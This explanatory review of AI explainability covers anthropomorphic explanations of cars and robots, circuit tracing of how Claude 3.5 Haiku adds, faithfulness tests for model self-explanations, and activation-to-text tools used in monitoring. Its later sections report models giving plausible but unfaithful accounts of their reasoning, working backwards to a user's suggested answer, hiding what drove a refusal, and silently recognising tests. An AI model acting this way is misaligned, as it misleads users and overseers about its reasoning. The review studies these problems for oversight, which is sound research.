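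These percentages include more than explanations by purpose. "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire, but "The fridge was empty" also counted as anthropomorphic, because the robot must have perceived the fridge, even though that explanation is mechanistic in the terms used here. People seem to have been selective about which mental capacities they gave the robots, since only four of the 1,800 explanations mentioned a feeling.

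Only two explanations mentioned an action the robot could have taken instead. In one, a robot hung up the washing instead of using the tumble dryer, to save money. Miller's claim that people's explanations are contrastive may still hold, because people can leave the contrast unstated. But an algorithm that always states the alternative would produce explanations unlike most of these.

Even an open question can favour one kind of answer. Kopecka and Such first asked how the robot should explain its action, but people wrote things like "Try this cafe", which isn't an explanation, so they changed the question to "Why did the robot do it?" Joo, Yousif and Keil point out in *Implicit questions shape information preferences* that "why" can mean "how did this come about?" or "what is it for?" Asking "What made the robot do that?" might well lead fewer people to answer with a purpose.

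### Treating a car as if it wanted something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. It means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires, and working out what such an agent would do. If Mary wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, she will probably go to the fridge. On Dennett's view, this method works equally well whether or not the system really has beliefs. Two people who disagree about whether a car has a mind can both predict that it will stop by working out what a car that "wants" to avoid pedestrians would do.

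People also talk like this about simple machines, as when they complain that a laptop won't talk to the printer, without necessarily believing that the laptop has a mind. Similarly, the driving explanation "It stopped to let them cross" could describe what the car wanted or what its designers built it to do. The raters' question about goals, desires and intentions didn't distinguish between the two.

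The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and others have suggested that goals are so useful in explanations because they are robust, meaning that they lead to the same result under many circumstances. If I intend to drive home and my usual road is closed, I will take another road and still get home. Someone who knows my goal can therefore predict much more than someone who knows only that I turned left because the traffic light was green.

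Explaining what a car does by its purpose works only if the car really pursues that purpose. Suppose that one car stops for any person in the road, and another has learned to stop when it detects people next to painted stripes. Both stop for pedestrians at a marked crossing, and "it stopped to let them cross" sounds right for both. If the pedestrians step out further along the road, where there are no stripes, only the first car stops. A mechanistic explanation that mentioned the stripes would have warned people about the second car, while the explanation by purpose would have encouraged them to step out.

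An explanation by purpose thus makes more predictions than a mechanistic one, and does more damage if it is false. The writers couldn't have known which kind of car they were watching. They saw a few seconds of animation and had no access to any software that made the blue car's decisions, so nobody can measure the fidelity of what they wrote. The researchers designed each scene to bring out safety, comfort or saving time to different degrees, but checking whether the writers recognised this would test whether they understood the scene's designers rather than an AI system. With a real planner, researchers could remove the stripes in a simulator, as CEMA's approach would allow, and see whether the car still stopped.

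Researchers who study other AI systems disagree about how far to describe them in psychological terms. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that attributing something like beliefs and desires to an AI system may help to predict and explain it without settling whether it has a mind, but warns that psychological principles that hold for people may not hold for AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is more sceptical. For example, it questions whether a language model can be "pretending", since a pretender has to keep its own identity separate from the one it adopts, and it is unclear whether a model has an identity of its own. Saying that a car has a destination is much safer, because engineers can look up the destination in the planner.

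### From liking a purpose to understanding the car

Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't show whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a car will do. The best-rated teleological answer in the crossing scene, that the car was obeying the law and keeping people safe, would explain almost any cautious action, so it probably gives people little help in predicting when this car will stop. The bank's explanation that it refuses risky applicants to limit its losses has the same weakness, since it applies equally to everyone the bank refuses.

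Raters may also not have considered whether the explanations were true. One answer about China's population cited a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly. The psychologists who ran that experiment suspect that when people judge how good an explanation is, they may simply assume that its causes are real.

Some evidence suggests that explaining a technology's purpose can improve understanding. *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context* reports that people who read functional explanations of the technology felt they understood it better than people who read mechanistic ones, and did better on an objective measure. But the explanations were meant to help people decide whether to consent to a technology. Knowing its purpose is useful for that task, which is different from predicting one decision by a particular car.

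According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people feel that they understand a device less well when they think about its mechanism. This could count against mechanistic explanations, but it could also mean that thinking about the mechanism makes people notice what they don't know, which might help a passenger decide whether to watch the road.

The explanation people want also depends on how they plan to use it. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three studies in which people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the kind of inference their task required. The people who rated the driving explanations had no other task. An engineer looking for a fault might prefer to hear about the painted stripes, even if a passenger would rather hear about the pedestrians.

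### Who gets the blame

Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could play down its responsibility by describing its car as having purposes. Saying after an accident that "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" presents the car as a driver who did its best, and draws attention away from the people who designed it. A well-meaning designer might do the same unintentionally.

Experiments support part of this worry. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, found in three studies that people who see a mind in an AI system are more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more of the blame or credit for a result when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

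Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In one version of their story, a user told the system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and the system chose hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame for the system rose from 47 in the first version to 74 in the second, while blame for the user fell from 87 to 50. This is reasonable, since the second user had asked for nothing illegal, but it also suggests that people care a great deal about who chose the means. A sentence such as "the car decided to overtake in order to save time" presents the car as having made that choice.

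People blamed the developer even when they also blamed the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, people judged the developer to be a major cause of the theft. Their ratings of the user fell, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. However, these participants had read exactly what the developer did wrong, which a passenger who hears only what the car "wanted" would not know.

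None of these experiments compared two wordings of the same explanation, so the size of the effect of wording alone is unknown. An experiment could measure it by describing the same crash in three ways: "the car swerved to avoid a cyclist", "the car swerved because its sensors detected a cyclist" and "the engineers programmed the car to swerve around cyclists". The third description gives a purpose, as the first does, but attributes it to the engineers.

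## How a language model adds two numbers and how it says it does

A language model can write a self-explanation, an account of why it gave an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such account with what they found inside the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

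Most people would say the same. But the researchers found no sign of carrying inside the model. They found two paths working in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. It added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and arrived at about 92.
- The other path worked out only the last digit. The model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

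Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Haiku's explanation is therefore right about combining the 6 and the 9, but apparently wrong about the carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and to explain by different processes. It learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training data, which people wrote about their own methods. The result is plausible but not faithful, and a user couldn't tell from reading it, because carrying is a correct way to get 95.

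### Changing the activity inside a network

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer until they determine the next word. Researchers with access to the model can overwrite some of these numbers, let the later layers run as usual, and see whether the output changes.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity that represented Texas with activity that represented California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Its answer therefore depended on an intermediate step about the state, although the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

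The difficult part is knowing which numbers to change, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the team dealt with this:

1. Train a substitute for the parts of the network that contain its neurons. The substitute tries to produce the same results from "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each word or piece of a word.
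2. Run a prompt and label the active features by reading other texts that activate them.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. Remove the features that hardly affect the output, group similar ones by hand, and draw the rest as a graph.
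5. Return to the original model, suppress one group at a time, and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. The estimate of about 92 hardly changed. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but did not change the last digit. However, suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, when adding 6 to itself should have given 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiments are better evidence that there are two separate paths than they are for every detail of how each path works.

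The same features were also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Haiku used them to complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the year changed to 1998.

### What the graph leaves out

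The graph describes the substitute, which can differ from the real model. In a test on a smaller model, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only half the time, though the researchers had left out the easiest words. When they study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the substitute match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

The substitute model can also produce the same outputs as the original model through different causes. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The correlation was 0.72, which is good but means the graph can still be wrong. When they made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in the layers after that.

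This makes the absence of a carry step less certain than the existence of the two paths. An intervention can confirm that a path exists, but a path missing from the graph may still be in the part that nobody can interpret. The original graphs also didn't explain what determined which earlier words the model drew on at each step. A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds this information.

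The graphs are also hard to read. Even a short prompt can produce one with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues usually prune about nine in ten features, which reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers simplified further by hand to make the diagram of the two paths. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours.

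The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This reports their own satisfaction, and satisfaction was a poor measure of understanding in most of the experiments with lay people. Their interventions are much better evidence, since they could have shown that a graph was wrong. But the interventions are evidence of the graphs' fidelity, and don't show that anyone else would understand Haiku better after seeing the diagram.

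The substitute may be unnecessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict what they do. A graph made from the model's own neurons would remove one source of error, but it might be no easier to read.

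Some language models may not use these two paths to add. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, rather like moving a hand around a clock.

### Testing a simple account against the network

"It carried the 1" and "it combined an estimate with a last digit" are both simple accounts of a complicated network. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test such accounts. Researchers write an account as a small structural causal model and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They make the same intervention on the causal model and the network, and compare the results.

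Let *V* be a variable in the account and *N* the matching part of the network. The researchers run the network on a second input *s*, copy the activity of *N*, and insert it while the network processes the original input *b*. The account passes if

Network(*b*, with *N* set to *N*(*s*)) = Account(*b*, with *V* set to *V*(*s*))

for many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs for which this holds is a measure of the account's fidelity.

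Suppose *b* is 36 + 59 and *s* is 12 + 31, which involves no carrying. If Haiku carries, some part of it must hold the carried digit. Copying that part's activity from *s* to *b* should change the carried 1 to 0, so the model should answer 85. According to the other account, no part holds a carried digit, but one part holds the estimate. Copying the estimate of about 43 from *s* should produce 45, the closest number that ends in 5. Both accounts predict 95 for the original sum but different answers after these interventions.

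Swapping Texas for California was a test of this kind on one pair of inputs. Copying has an advantage over suppression because it inserts activity that the network normally produces. Suppression can push a network into a state that never occurs otherwise, which may be why one of the answers was 91.

The result depends on how the researchers match variables to parts of the network. If the mapping is complicated enough, they can make almost any account fit, so it has to be simple or fixed in advance. An account that passes under those conditions is a good candidate for an explanation people can understand, because it is small enough to read and the test has checked what it leaves out.

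### Changing the question and comparing the explanation

Most people who use a language model can't see its activations, but they can change the question. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Haiku had to work out 5 × cos(23423), which it can't do, and the user said they had got 4. Haiku wrote out steps that led to 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the steps led to that answer instead, which an outsider could have discovered without the graph.

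In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a measurement. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

To measure the effect of a concept such as gender, Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the answers don't change and grows as they move apart. For the swap it is

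0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

They compare this with the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason, which is zero for gender. A question's fidelity score is the correlation between these two numbers across all the concepts in the question.

In a second example, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. These are its results:

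| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation is −0.5, because the explanations always cited something that hardly mattered and never cited what mattered most. The published score is −0.34, because Matton and colleagues' statistical model also uses information from other questions. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The model seems to have refused to choose partly because the question mentioned wealth, probably as a result of safety training, but its explanations didn't mention this.

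A correlation can also make a model look better than it is. If gender were the only concept that affected the answers, and the model mentioned gender in just 5% of its explanations and never mentioned any other concept, the score would be a perfect 1. Matton and colleagues therefore recommend looking at which influential concepts the explanations leave out as well as at the score.

They tested three models, none newer than June 2024, on 30 questions about social bias and 30 medical ones. GPT-3.5, the oldest, scored highest on both sets, with 0.75 on the bias questions and 0.50 on the medical ones. GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this is weak evidence that newer models score lower. GPT-4o also rewrote the questions and judged which concepts the explanations cited, so its mistakes could have affected every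 score.

### Predicting the model's other answers

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed testing whether a reader can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model's explanation is that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

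Chen and colleagues call this property counterfactual simulatability and measure it in two ways. Precision is how often readers' predictions match the model's answers, counting only questions whose answers they can predict from the explanation. Generality is how varied those questions are. "Dolphins swim with their tails" might give a reader accurate expectations about whales but none about starfish, so it could be precise without being general.

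In their experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was low and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of might therefore not help them predict its behavior. The test also suits some tasks better than others. Knowing that a model's summaries include the key event lets a reader predict that a summary of an Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not how the summary will be worded.

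More recent results are better, but the readers were language models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted other models' behaviour with and without those models' self-explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, equivalent to accuracy rising from 70% to 80%. The self-explanations therefore contain information about how the models decide. This doesn't show that people can use it, because a language model may find clues in a text that a person would miss.

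*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own prediction would change, as Mayne and colleagues had done. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. They stayed close in meaning to the original, and larger models' edits overlapped more with the words people considered relevant. Fidelity and plausibility rose together, perhaps because larger models rely more on the same words as people do. If so, their faithful explanations sound natural because their reasons are more like ours, which would not help with a task like addition, where the model's method differs from ours.

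The studies differ on whether larger models explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found steady improvement with size among the Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones, and suggests that size stops mattering above a modest level of ability. The studies may differ partly because of the tests they use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests are different proxies for fidelity with different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

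*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests don't suit self-explanations. A language model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats the same question, so a single run proves little. Matton and colleagues' method avoids this problem by collecting 50 replies to each version of a question. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. This is harder to avoid, because the results of testing a model that has to explain itself may not apply when the same model just answers.

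### Turning activations into text

Self-explanations and written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers have therefore developed tools that translate a model's activations into words, so that people don't have to rely only on what the model writes.

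Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They conclude that a model can report and reason with a small set of its internal representations, and that much more of its processing is automatic. Haiku's two paths may belong to the automatic part, which would explain why it couldn't describe them, but the addition experiment didn't test this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version of the tool that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

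Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions instead of single concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Both get a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

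Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed that the model had sometimes recognised it was being tested but hadn't said so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents that could read such descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description only has to help the second copy rebuild the activation. In principle, training could produce a private code between the two copies, in which a sentence about gardening meant "this is a test". A description could also be accurate about what an activation contains but wrong about why the model acted. For example, an activation may contain the user's occupation even if it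 has no effect on the answer.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team now focuses on safety research that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

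Researchers could test whether a description is faithful by editing it. If the text reads "the model believes it is in a test", they could change "a test" to "a real conversation", have the second copy turn the new text into an activation, and insert that activation into the model. If the model then behaves as it does in real conversations, the belief was probably a cause of its behaviour. If nothing changes, the description may have been true but irrelevant to the behaviour. They would also need to insert an activation rebuilt from the unedited text, to check that rebuilding alone doesn't change the behaviour.

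Addition would be another good test, because the interventions on Haiku have already shown part of how it adds. A faithful description of the activity during 36 + 59 should mention a total of about 92 and a last digit of 5. If it mentioned a carried 1 instead, that would suggest the describing copy was repeating what people usually say about addition, as Haiku did.

To find out whether people understand the descriptions, researchers could adapt the two-phase design of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which people predict a model's behaviour before and after they see its explanations. One group would read the real descriptions, and a placebo group would read descriptions of unrelated activations. The best participants would be people who check models before release, since they already have to act on such texts. The researchers should include known errors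 in some descriptions to see whether readers notice them or believe anything that sounds like a thought.
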